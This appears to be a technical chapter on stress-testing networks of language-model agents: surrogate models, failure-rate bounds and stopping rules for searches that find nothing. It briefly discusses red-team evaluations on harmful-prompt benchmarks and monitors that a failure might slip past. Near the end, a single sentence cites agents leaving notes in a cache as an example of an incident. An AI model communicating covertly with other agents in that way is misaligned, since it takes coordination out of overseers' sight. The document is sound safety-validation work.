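Language models are most useful for proposing kinds of disturbance, while a numerical search is better at choosing when, where and how strongly to apply them. Mughees and colleagues already divide the work this way. Their language model chooses a pattern, such as a sudden rise in engine load, and can give ranges for its size and timing. A sampling program then picks values from those ranges. Parashar and Fan suggest that numerical methods could tune the speeds and distances once a language model has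 proposed the scenario.

Suppose a language model proposes 20 kinds of false message for the relay network. The engineer first sends each kind to all 200 agents at once, which takes 20 runs. If three kinds cause a failure, the engineer can use Random Chemistry to search for the smallest set of recipients for each, which takes about 81 runs per kind. The whole search takes about 263 runs, or just over a million model calls.

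The first step would miss a message that works only when few agents receive it, for example because a monitor would trip if too many agents accepted it. It would also miss failures that need two kinds of message together. Testing every pair of the 20 kinds on all the agents would take another 190 runs. With 200 kinds there would be 19,900 pairs, so the engineer also needs the language model to keep its list short.

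## Cutting the cost of each trial with surrogate models

Testing all 19,900 pairs of 200 false messages on the relay network would take about 80 million model calls. A surrogate model can reduce this number by predicting most of the results from far fewer full runs. Engineers fit it to the simulator's results or to measurements of its parts.

### Predicting a run from its neighbours

A Gaussian process is a common surrogate for a simulator that takes a lot of computation to run. It assumes that similar settings lead to similar scores. For any untested setting, it predicts a score and gives a standard deviation, which is small near tested settings and larger far from them.

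A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), says how closely the scores at settings x and x′ should vary together. If X is the list of tested settings and y their scores, the prediction at x is

mean = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x)

where each K is a table of kernel values. These formulas assume an average score of zero before any runs.

Bayesian optimisation uses these predictions to decide what to run next:

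1. Run the simulator at a few widely spaced settings.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to the scores.
3. Choose the next setting with a selection rule that considers both the prediction and its uncertainty.
4. Run the simulator there, refit, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Suppose an engineer can vary how urgently a false notice is worded, from 0 to 10. The robustness score is 50 minus the highest percentage of agents that act on the notice, so a score below zero is a failure. Five runs, at settings 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10, give scores of 40, 30, 10, −20 and −10. Before the runs, the surrogate's prediction at every setting has mean 0 and standard deviation 30, and the correlation between the scores at two settings is exp(−distance/4).

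Setting 8 has a correlation of 0.61 with each of its tested neighbours, 6 and 10, which have a correlation of 0.37 with each other. With this kernel, only the nearest run on each side affects the prediction. Each neighbour therefore gets a weight of 0.61/(1 + 0.37) = 0.44, and the prediction is 0.44 × (−20 − 10), or about −13. The variance is 900 × (1 − 2 × 0.44 × 0.61), which gives a standard deviation of about 20.

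| Untested setting | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Prediction minus two standard deviations | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 15 | 4 | 1% |
| 3 | 19 | 15 | −10 | 10% |
| 5 | −5 | 15 | −35 | 63% |
| 7 | −16 | 18 | −52 | 82% |
| 8 | −13 | 20 | −54 | 74% |
| 9 | −11 | 18 | −47 | 74% |

The choice of the sixth run depends on what the engineer wants to find. To find the worst setting, the engineer can pick the one with the lowest value of the predicted score minus two standard deviations. That is setting 8, whose predicted score is slightly better than setting 7's but more uncertain. To find the boundary between safe and failing settings, the engineer can pick the setting with the highest value of P(1 − P), where P is the chance of failure. That is setting 5, whose chance of failure is closest to 50%.

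If 90% of agents act on the notice at setting 8, the score there is −40. Refitting lowers the prediction at setting 7 from −16 to −29 and leaves the predictions below setting 6 unchanged. The engineer has learned more about how bad the failure can get, but hasn't narrowed down the boundary where it begins. Estimating how often the system fails depends mainly on that boundary, because the failure probability is the total probability of all settings on the failing side.

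### Estimating a failure rate from the surrogate

A: *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) combines three rules for choosing which settings to simulate. The first picks settings where the surrogate's prediction is uncertain, the second refines the boundary between failure and success, and the third samples likely settings where the surrogate predicts failure. The first two favour likely settings early on, but less so as the search continues. The simulator only has to report whether each run failed.

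They tested a neural network that detects runways in images from a flight simulator. The search varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. Of its 999 runs, 571 failed, whereas direct sampling would have produced about six failures. To estimate the failure probability, they used the surrogate to classify each point on a fine grid as safe or failing, then added up the probabilities of the failing points. The estimate was 0.58% and had settled after just over 400 runs. Direct sampling would need about 17,000 runs for a 10% error.

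The true failure rate for the runway detector is unknown, so the evidence for accuracy comes from invented problems. In two of them, estimates from 999 evenly spread or random runs were off by 17% to 58%, while estimates from the three rules were off by less than 1%. A separate test allowed only 90 runs on a problem with two unconnected failing regions. Refining the boundary alone gave an error of 94%, because the search can concentrate on one region and miss the other. Exploration alone gave an error of 4.4%. Adding the other two rules reduced the error only slightly, to 3.6%, but raised the share of runs that failed from 4% to 30%.

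All of these problems had two inputs. A grid with 500 values per input has 250,000 points for two inputs, but 125 million for three. The time to fit a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of runs, so fitting takes about eight times as long when the number of runs doubles.

### Choosing a design that rarely fails

In *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization*, Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke (2026) look for the design least likely to fail when manufacturing slightly changes each copy. A memory cell in a chip, for example, may have to fail less than once in a million to 100 million cases. They fit a Gaussian process as a surrogate for the design's performance, then use importance sampling on the surrogate to estimate how often random changes push performance past its limit.

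Their best method, a version of the "knowledge gradient", chooses the run with the largest expected reduction in the logarithm of the lowest achievable failure probability. It therefore concentrates on the parts of the boundary near promising designs, whereas an older method maps the whole boundary evenly. They compared the methods on 12 invented problems with 2 to 16 inputs, repeating each test 30 times. The knowledge gradient was best or joint best on ten problems. Its advantage disappeared when the boundary was a circle, because every part of the boundary then mattered equally.

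An engineer could use the same approach to choose how many agents must approve an action or how often a monitor checks messages. But an estimated failure probability of one in ten million comes from the surrogate's shape and the disturbance model, because nobody has run the full simulation ten million times. Buckingham and colleagues could check each of their designs with about a million evaluations because their test functions take almost no time to compute.

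### Why populations of agents are harder

Agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals, violate the assumption that similar settings give similar results. In *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates*, Saves, Mastio and colleagues (2026) simulated foxes hunting bandicoots, which are small marsupials. They varied 13 parameters, such as the growth rate of grass and the share of land open to hunting. After 3,250 runs to narrow the parameter ranges, they ran 650 combinations 20 times each, for another 13,000 runs. Each run ended in extinction, survival of the prey alone, or coexistence.

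A neural network trained as a surrogate correctly predicted the outcome of 80.1% of runs. Always predicting the typical outcome for each combination of parameters would have been right in only 89.6%, because chance decided the rest. The network's errors were mostly near the boundary between coexistence and the extinction of the foxes, where a failure search requires accuracy. Interactions between parameters accounted for 69% of the variation in the predicted chance of coexistence, so varying one parameter at a time would have missed most of that variation. The same number of relay runs would take 52 million model calls.

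*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) warns that standard methods often cannot separate a simulator's noise from the surrogate's own errors. This matters because repeating runs at the same setting measures the noise, but only runs at new settings can reduce the surrogate's errors.

Settings may also be of different kinds, and some exist only if the engineer has chosen a particular option. *Hierarchical Bayesian optimization of an aircraft-based multi-agent system-of-systems* (Saves, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated firefighting fleet whose aircraft can switch tactics after a set time or at a set distance from the fire. The time limit has no effect if the fleet switches by distance. To compare two designs, the paper's kernel uses the ordinary distance for a setting that both have, adds nothing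 for a setting that neither has, and adds a fixed penalty for a setting that only one has. Agent networks have the same structure, since a limit on the size of an agent's memory matters only if the agent has a memory.

None of this solves the problem of a failure that never appears in the training runs. If an engineer fits a surrogate to 1,000 ordinary relay runs, almost certainly all of them will be safe. The surrogate could learn to predict "safe" every time, which would be right in 99.9999% of future runs but useless for finding the failure.

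### Correcting the surrogate during the search

A search that relies only on a surrogate tends to end at a false optimum, a setting that looks good because the surrogate is wrong about it. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (Habtemariam and Lee, 2026) avoids this by running the full simulator in every round of calibration, the search for parameters that make a model's output match given data.

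In each round, an optimiser proposes 50 candidates and the surrogate ranks them. The simulator then runs the top 25, and the surrogate learns from the results. Over 50 rounds, this takes 1,275 evaluations instead of 2,500. The study compared 48 combinations of optimiser, surrogate and measure of fit, including eight without a surrogate, on an asset-pricing model with four free parameters and a growth model with seven.

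| Model | Reduction in parameter error | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|
| Asset pricing | 20.0% | 32.1% |
| Economic growth | 63.8% | 61.1% |

These figures compare the best combinations with and without a surrogate. The time savings are convincing, since all 40 surrogate combinations for the asset-pricing model were faster than all eight others. The accuracy gains are unconvincing because they come from picking the best of 40 combinations after only five runs of each. No surrogate significantly improved accuracy, averaged over the measures of fit, for either model, and two simple surrogates significantly reduced it for the asset-pricing model with one of the optimisers.

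This scheme has a serious gap when used to search for failures. In each round, it does full runs of the candidates that the surrogate ranks highly but not of those it rejects. This catches false alarms, but a failure that the surrogate misclassifies as safe may never get a full run.

### Building a surrogate from measured agents

An engineer can measure how one agent responds and calculate what many such agents would do together, instead of fitting a surrogate to runs of the whole population. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested this on networks of 1,000 agents running a small open model, mistral:7b. Some agents start by sharing a political post. Each of the others learns how many of its contacts have shared it and decides whether to do the same. If it declines, it decides again whenever that number rises.

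They measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares when m of its k contacts have done so, with 200 queries for each combination of m and k. An agent that sees the number of sharing contacts rise one at a time to m has had m chances, so the probability that it has shared by then is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

If each chance is 20%, for example, an agent has shared with a probability of 49% after three.

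Two methods extend the results for one agent to the population. The first keeps the simulated network but replaces each model call with a random draw from f. The second, mean-field theory, does without individual agents. It starts with a guess at the probability q that a contact shares, calculates how many sharing contacts agents would then have, and uses F to work out how many agents would share. That gives a new q, and the calculation repeats until q stops changing. A tipping point is the initial fraction of agents sharing at which the final cascade jumps from small to large.

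Both methods predicted the full simulations well. The table compares tipping points, defined as the share of initial sharers at which the cascade reaches half of the agents. Each range covers the four posts.

| Network | Full simulation | Mean-field theory |
|---|---|---|
| Random links, about five contacts per agent | 5.9% to 20.6% | 5.8% to 21.1% |
| A few hubs with many contacts | 5.6% to 14.7% | 4.4% to 13.3% |

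The predictions were less accurate for the network with hubs. Baumann and Starnini attribute the differences near the tipping points to that network's limited size. One post, about defunding the police, also spread slightly earlier than predicted from its measured response.

Agents that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, while those that saw 20 of 100 share it did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. Many earlier models would miss this difference because they assume that only the fraction of sharing contacts matters. Averaging the responses over all numbers of contacts gave poor predictions. For the network with hubs, it put the tipping point at 1% of agents or less, so almost any post would be predicted to go viral.

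The averaged response can also miss a cascade, as it did on a sparse network where a post about gun rights spread from a small initial group to most agents. Agents with three contacts shared this post 82% of the time after one contact had, but the averaged response gave 45%. An engineer therefore can't assume that a simplified response will overestimate risk.

The measurements took about two million queries per post, as many model calls as 500 relay runs. Most of these queries were for hubs with up to 155 contacts. In the networks with random links, no agent had more than 18 contacts, so about 34,000 queries would have been enough. Once the measurements are done, simulated runs need no model calls, so the engineer can run even a long trigger-set search.

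### What the measured response leaves out

The agreement is less surprising given that each agent saw only the post and the two counts, had no memory, and made a single yes-or-no decision, so f described everything that could affect that decision. The study also used one model, one prompt and artificial networks in which an agent's contacts are rarely linked to one another. The response of agents that write their own messages, remember earlier ones and use tools would depend on much more than two numbers.

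Estimating the probability of a rare response also takes far more than 200 queries. A relay that accepts a false notice 1% of the time has a 13% chance of never accepting one in 200 queries, and the surrogate would then assign the failure zero probability. About 10,000 queries for each of the three relays would give the network's failure probability to within about 17%. Direct sampling needs 34 million full runs for the same precision.

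That saving depends on knowing which agents are the relays and on the relays' errors being independent. Measuring each relay separately would not reveal a fault they share, such as the faulty update.

### Confirming results on the full simulator

Since a surrogate can err in either direction, the engineer should use it to choose runs and the full simulator to judge them:

1. Run the full simulator at widely spread settings, repeating some to measure the noise.
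2. Fit the surrogate and search it for likely failures and for the boundary.
3. Run the most promising settings on the full simulator, several times each if the results vary. Count a failure only if it occurs there.
4. Reserve part of the budget for random full runs where the surrogate predicts safety.
5. Refit the surrogate with all the results and search again.
6. For the final estimate, draw fresh runs from both the predicted-failure and predicted-safe groups.

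Without the fourth step, the engineer can't tell a safe region from one that the surrogate has misjudged, as happened with Part-X on the F-16 benchmark. The step is easy to skip because most of its runs end safely.

Suppose the surrogate predicts failure in 1% of runs drawn from the disturbance model. The engineer makes 200 full runs from that 1%, and 150 of them fail. In 1,000 full runs from the other 99%, two fail. The estimated failure rate is then

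0.01 × 150/200 + 0.99 × 2/1,000 ≈ 0.95%.

About a fifth of the total comes from runs that the surrogate classified as safe, even though 99.8% of those classifications were correct. If the engineer draws the runs in each group at random from the disturbance model, the estimate is correct on average however poor the surrogate is. If the engineer chooses runs any other way, they have to weight the results, as in importance sampling.

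A poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise, and two failures are too few to measure its misses accurately. Rarer misses may not show up at all. If the surrogate had missed the failure through the scheduler and its backup, which occurs in one run in 10,000, all 1,000 checks would probably have found no failure.

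## When to stop, and what a search that finds nothing shows

A thousand random runs without a failure still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability p, then n independent runs from the disturbance model are all safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

In the relay example, 3,000 runs without a failure take 12 million model calls and give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, a thousand times the true rate. A bound of one in a million requires 3 million runs without a failure, but at its true rate the relay network has a 95% chance of failing at least once in that many runs. Even a network that fails on average once in ten million runs would have a 26% chance of doing so.

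Corso and colleagues also give a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality. It holds for any failure rate but is very loose for small ones, so bounding the rate at 0.1% would take about 1.8 million runs without a failure.

A search that finds no failures also does little to distinguish between two low failure rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 is 77% as likely to pass all of them as a model that responds harmfully to one in 2,000. Passing the whole benchmark is therefore almost no evidence that a developer has halved the rate.

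The runs must also be independent. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false alarms in tests of 20 components, which puts an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component separately in each test condition gives 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper treats that figure as descriptive only. In the relay network, agents in the same run read one another's messages, so 3,000 runs count as 3,000 trials rather than 600,000.

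### Why a clean search gives no such bound

The 3/n formula requires every run to have the same chance of failing as a run in real operation. An adaptive search chooses its runs based on earlier results, so their chance of failing is unknown. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters with ACAS X, 2,000 passes of tree search found no near collision, but 3/2,000 is not a valid bound on the chance of a near collision in any of them.

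A search that finds no failures is sometimes stronger evidence than random runs that find none, because the search is designed to look for them. But a badly scored search can be less likely to find a failure than random sampling. With a flat penalty, for example, adaptive stress testing of the relay network tends to abandon the runs closest to failure.

An engineer can keep a valid bound on the failure probability by making some of the runs random. DNV recommends a "defensive mixture", in which some runs come from a proposal distribution aimed at failures and the rest from the ordinary disturbance model. If 3,000 of 6,000 runs are random and nothing fails, the random runs give a bound of 0.1%. The other 3,000 cannot lower it, because nobody knows how likely they were to hit a failure that remains undiscovered.

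### What coverage rules out

When a search finds nothing, engineers often report how much of the space it covered. What this rules out depends on the measure.

Corso and colleagues describe two measures of how evenly runs fill the space of disturbances. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested point. If dispersion is 0.1 and no run failed, no ball with a radius above 0.1 can consist entirely of failures, but smaller failing regions may remain. Star discrepancy is the largest difference between a region's share of the runs and its share of the space, so it helps reveal neglected regions. Neither measure uses the disturbance model, so neither gives a failure rate. Both also become impractical with many inputs, as do the grids used with surrogate models.

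Software testers often require every combination of settings for any t factors to appear in at least one run. In the relay network with t = 3, every trio of agents must show all eight patterns of acceptance and rejection across the runs. That makes about 10.5 million patterns, but each run contains 1.3 million of them. About 150 coin-toss runs, which take 600,000 model calls, have a 98% chance of covering every pattern, and if they do, they are certain to include the relay failure.

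This is a strong result for so few runs, and it does not require knowing which agents matter. Like Random Chemistry, though, it relies on extra acceptances never preventing a failure. A monitor that halts the network when more than ten agents accept would stop essentially every coin-toss run before the patterns in it could cause a failure. If each run can have at most ten acceptances, covering every trio takes at least 10,945 runs.

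Full three-way coverage is also weak evidence about the failure rate. Even if it rules out every failure that three or fewer acceptances can cause, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, because at least four agents accept in 14% of ordinary runs.

*Behaviours seen.* Testers of ordinary software count which statements or branches of the code have run. For agents, the equivalent might be which tools they used or which pairs exchanged messages. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) uses only the number of statements or branches to derive a limit on how many random tests to run before more would barely improve coverage. The limit does not apply to searches that use earlier results to choose new tests, and there is no comparable list of everything an agent might do.

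A search can also cover every behaviour without covering every combination of behaviours. After 1,000 random relay runs, there is a 99% chance that every agent has both accepted and rejected the notice at least once, but only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the failure has occurred.

### The chance that the next run shows something new

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many species a survey has missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to fuzzing. The simplest is the Good–Turing estimate:

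chance that the next run shows a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (number of runs).

A type seen in only one run would have been new if that run had come last. If 12 types have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 runs, about 0.12% of the runs showed a type that no other run did, and the next run should have about the same chance of showing a new type. If every unseen failure would count as a new type, that chance is also an upper limit on the probability that the next run reveals an unseen failure. But the 0.12% is an estimate, and random variation can make it too low.

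The result depends heavily on what counts as a type. If the engineer classifies relay runs by which agents accept, the estimate after 10,000 runs is about 56%, because most combinations of agents have never appeared. If the engineer counts only how many relays accept, about 300 runs have one acceptance and three runs have two. No type has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although a run with three acceptances is still possible. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) replaces a count of zero with one, which here gives an estimate of one in 10,000, a hundred times the true probability.

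Lee and Böhme also correct an error that arises when one run shows many new things. In their example, the 100th run of a program enters a long, unexplored section of code, and the number of code blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives an impossible probability of 10.21. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such block. There are three, which gives 3%. In tests on eight real programs, this reduced the median error to about a fifth. An unusual run of an agent network could likewise produce dozens of new messages, and it should count only once.

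Even the corrected estimate is a rough guide to failures, because most new behaviour is harmless. For four programs with known bugs, its average error was 38 to 348 times the true chance of finding a new bug, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for the uncorrected estimate.

An engineer who checks the estimate after every run, and stops as soon as it drops below a target, will tend to stop when it is low by chance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on the chance that the next session shows a kind of failure not yet seen. The bound stays valid no matter when the engineer stops. They assume that developers can fix or plan for the kinds of failure they already know.

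The bound comes from an imagined series of bets. To test whether the chance of a new failure could be as high as u, a gambler starts with a stake of 1. Each session multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(u − Y), where Y is 1 if the session shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the true chance is u or more, the gambler cannot expect to gain, so a stake that reaches 20 is enough to reject u with 95% confidence. With λ = 1 and no new failures, the stake after n sessions is (1 + u)ⁿ, which reaches 20 when u is about 3/n. The full method averages over many values of λ and many starting times, because the chance of a new failure falls as testing continues. Averaging makes the bound somewhat looser than 3/n when nothing has failed, so the method does not reduce the testing needed for a network that has never failed.

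On records of real coding-agent sessions, the bound was tighter than Good–Turing bounds both with and without a correction for repeated checking. The basic version needs independent sessions drawn from expected use. Li and colleagues also extend it to tasks chosen adaptively or from another distribution, and to cheap automatic judges backed by some reliable labels.

### When the search learns from its own runs

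Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) explain in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that a fuzzer becomes more likely to find a particular error during a search, because it builds on a growing collection of inputs that reached new code. Estimators designed for random inputs give too much weight to the early runs, when that chance was lower, so they substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who trusts them might stop when reaching the target risk would take orders of magnitude more runs.

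Two corrections exist. The Reset estimator counts only what the fuzzer has seen once since it last added an input to its collection. The Mean Local estimator makes a separate estimate for each input in the collection and averages them according to how often the fuzzer picks each one. Lee and Böhme compared both with a version of Mean Local that counts runs instead of code blocks:

| Estimator | Typical error in adaptive fuzzing |
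|---|---|
| Reset | About 2,600 times too low |
| Mean Local | About 70 times too high |
| Mean Local, counting runs | About 33 times too high |

For safety, an estimate that is too high is better than one that is too low, but an error by a factor of 33 makes it hard to decide when to stop. Research on fuzzing has therefore identified the bias but has not yet produced a correction accurate enough to adopt.

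Even a perfect correction would give only the probability that the search's next run shows something new. That probability helps an engineer decide whether to continue, but it does not bound the failure rate in real operation, where nobody chooses the disturbances to find new behaviour.

### Planting failures to measure the search

A direct way to judge a search that found no failures is to test whether it can find known ones. An engineer plants faults in copies of the network, runs the same search on each copy with the same budget, and measures the share of faults it finds, which is called the search's power.

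Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the network has a certain kind of failure, and the search finds such failures 80% of the time. If it finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

P(failure exists | clean search) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%.

With a power of 50%, the probability would fall only to 11%, and with a power of 20%, to 17%. This calculation assumes that the search never reports a failure in a sound network. Kaur shows why false reports matter. If a test flags 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one clean result provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts on a benchmark where the two harm rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. If the test flags 85% of safe models instead of 10%, even five clean results provide less evidence than that one result did. An attack program can therefore have a high success rate and still provide little evidence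 when it finds nothing.

The power is also uncertain. If the search finds 16 of 20 planted failures, the 95% range for its power is about 56% to 94%, and the remaining probability of a failure could be from 1% to 10%. Planting failures also takes a lot of computation, because it requires 20 complete searches. With Random Chemistry on the relay network, that would be about 6.5 million model calls, which is still far fewer than the 12 billion needed for 3 million random runs.

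A power of 80% can also mean two things. If each search has an independent 80% chance of finding any failure, a second clean search lowers the probability of a failure from 5% to 1%. If the search always finds the same four-fifths of possible failures and never finds the rest, a second clean search leaves the probability at 5%. Repeating the search on each planted network shows which case is closer to the truth.

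The harder problem is that planted failures may not resemble unknown ones. Engineers plant the faults they can think of, and these are probably the ones they designed the search to find. Even a planted fault's apparent size can mislead. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* found that the traffic through the changed part of a component predicted the test results better than the share of the component's definition that the fault changed. In an agent network, for example, changing one word in a relay's prompt may be a larger fault than rewriting the whole prompt of an agent whose output nobody reads.

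Suppose that, of the 20% prior probability, 12 points cover failures like the planted ones and 8 cover failures the search cannot find at all, such as a shared fault missing from its disturbances. A clean search then lowers the total only to about 12%. The split is a judgment, but stating it is better than applying the 80% to every failure. Having a separate team plant the faults also helps, as does including reconstructions of real incidents that surprised their investigators. For example, a search of a simulated Artifactory could be tested on whether it finds agents leaving notes in the cache.

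### Failures that disappear on a second look

A search can also find a weakness that isn't there. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 scenarios 20 times each, and every scenario has the same 5% chance of failure. Two or three of them will fail at least five times by luck. The engineer would report their failure rates as 25% or more, at least five times the true rate.

The remedy is to keep discovery separate from confirmation. One failing run proves that a failure is possible, provided that it wasn't caused by an error in the judge or simulator. But estimating how often a scenario fails, or showing that it fails more often than another, requires new runs. In 100 new runs, the lucky scenarios would fail about five times, while one with a true rate of 25% would fail about 25 times.

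In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (August 2026) randomly divide tasks into a discovery half and a confirmation half. On the discovery half, they pick the best method of organising an agent's work and search for types of task where that method's advantage shrinks. They then fix the method and the task types and test them on the confirmation half.

The researchers used 80 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer, with 40 for discovery and 40 for confirmation. With the model Qwen3-8B, adding a planning step and a verifier raised the success rate by 3.75 percentage points on the discovery tasks but left it unchanged on the confirmation tasks. Each method had 80 attempts at the discovery tasks, so the gain was only three more successes. The search for weak spots did no better. When the researchers resampled the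 discovery tasks, its results changed too much to be worth reusing.

The vanished advantage does not prove that planning is useless, because with only 40 confirmation tasks, the procedure had about a 4% chance of confirming even a real ten-point drop in performance on the selected type of task. Xu and colleagues therefore planted a weakness in a larger simulated test with 200 confirmation tasks. The procedure selected the right type of task in 92.1% of trials and confirmed the weakness in 70.1% of those, so it did both in 64.6% of all trials. When there was no weakness, it wrongly reported one in less than 2% of trials.

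Strict confirmation thus prevented most false reports but missed about a third of the real weaknesses. For a safety team, "not confirmed" should mean the question is still open, especially if the possible failure is severe. Xu and colleagues use separate labels for a claim the data do not support, a search with no usable candidate, a test with too little data, and a pattern too unstable to reuse.

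### Choosing when to stop

| Stopping rule | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | A number of runs chosen in advance | The number may be far too small to show anything |
| No new failure types | A way to tell types apart, and a waiting period | The search may be stuck |
| Target bound | Random runs, or known sampling probabilities | Very low targets take too many runs |
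| Value of further search | The search's power, and the cost of a missed failure | Both are often guesses |

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget, and the engineer can calculate beforehand how much a search that finds no failures would show. Kaur suggests doing this calculation before every evaluation. If such a search would show almost nothing, the engineer can spend the money on a different kind of test.

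Stopping a search once nothing new appears is risky. Schiller (2026) found that fuzzers that collect novel inputs can limit their own progress, and that restarting them from time to time improved bug discovery. If nothing new appears, testers should therefore restart the search from different inputs before deciding to stop.

A more precise version is to stop when the number of types seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. In theory, if all types are equally likely, the number still unseen is then no larger than the number seen once. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test whether the rule also works for real programs and adaptive fuzzers. Until there are results, the rule is a reasonable warning sign but not a guarantee.

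An engineer can use the planted failures to work out the value of another search. Suppose a failure would cost $1 million and each search costs $3,000. After one clean search, there is a 4.8% chance that a failure remains, and a second search would have an 80% chance of finding it. The second search is therefore worth about $38,000, a third about $7,900 and a fourth about $1,600, so the engineer should stop after three. This assumes that each search has an independent chance of success. If the method can never find the remaining failures, even the second search is worth nothing, and the engineer should switch methods.

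### What a report of a clean search should state

A result of zero is hard to interpret on its own. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one selected report from each of several AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's was a count of tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Google's Gemini report allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. These counts cannot go directly into the 3/n formula. If a model fails all 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, treating the attempts as 300 independent trials gives a limit of 1% on its success rate. Treating the tasks as ten trials gives a limit of 26% on the share of such tasks it can solve. A reported 0% may also be a small nonzero rate that the developer rounded down.

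The table lists what a reader needs, with invented entries for a network like the relay example.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure event, and who or what judges it | More than half of 200 agents act on a false notice within 20 rounds, according to the simulator's own records |
| Disturbances the search could vary | Each agent's decision to accept or reject; no shared faults or changes to tools |
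| Disturbance model | 1% error rate, measured on 10,000 queries; independence between agents assumed |
| Budget and stopping rule | 10,000 runs (40 million model calls), set in advance |
| How the runs were chosen | 3,000 random; 7,000 steered, with 20 restarts |
| Upper bound on the failure rate | 0.1%, from the random runs only |
| Coverage | All patterns of acceptance and rejection for every pair of agents |
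| Search power | 16 of 20 planted three-agent failures found; none of five planted shared faults |
| Closest approach to failure | 12% of agents acted on the notice |
| Candidates that did not hold up | Two scenarios, each with no failures in 100 new runs |
| Versions tested | Models, prompts, tools, permissions and simulator |

The row on search power shows that the search was fairly good at finding failures that need three separate mistakes but useless for finding shared faults, so another 10,000 runs of the same kind would be a poor use of money.

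Engineers should also keep a full record of the runs behind the table. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to shorten language-model evaluations, warns that adaptive tests give each model a different sequence of questions, which may no longer represent the whole benchmark. Without a log of the runs in order, nobody else can reproduce the search or work out which parts of the space it covered poorly.
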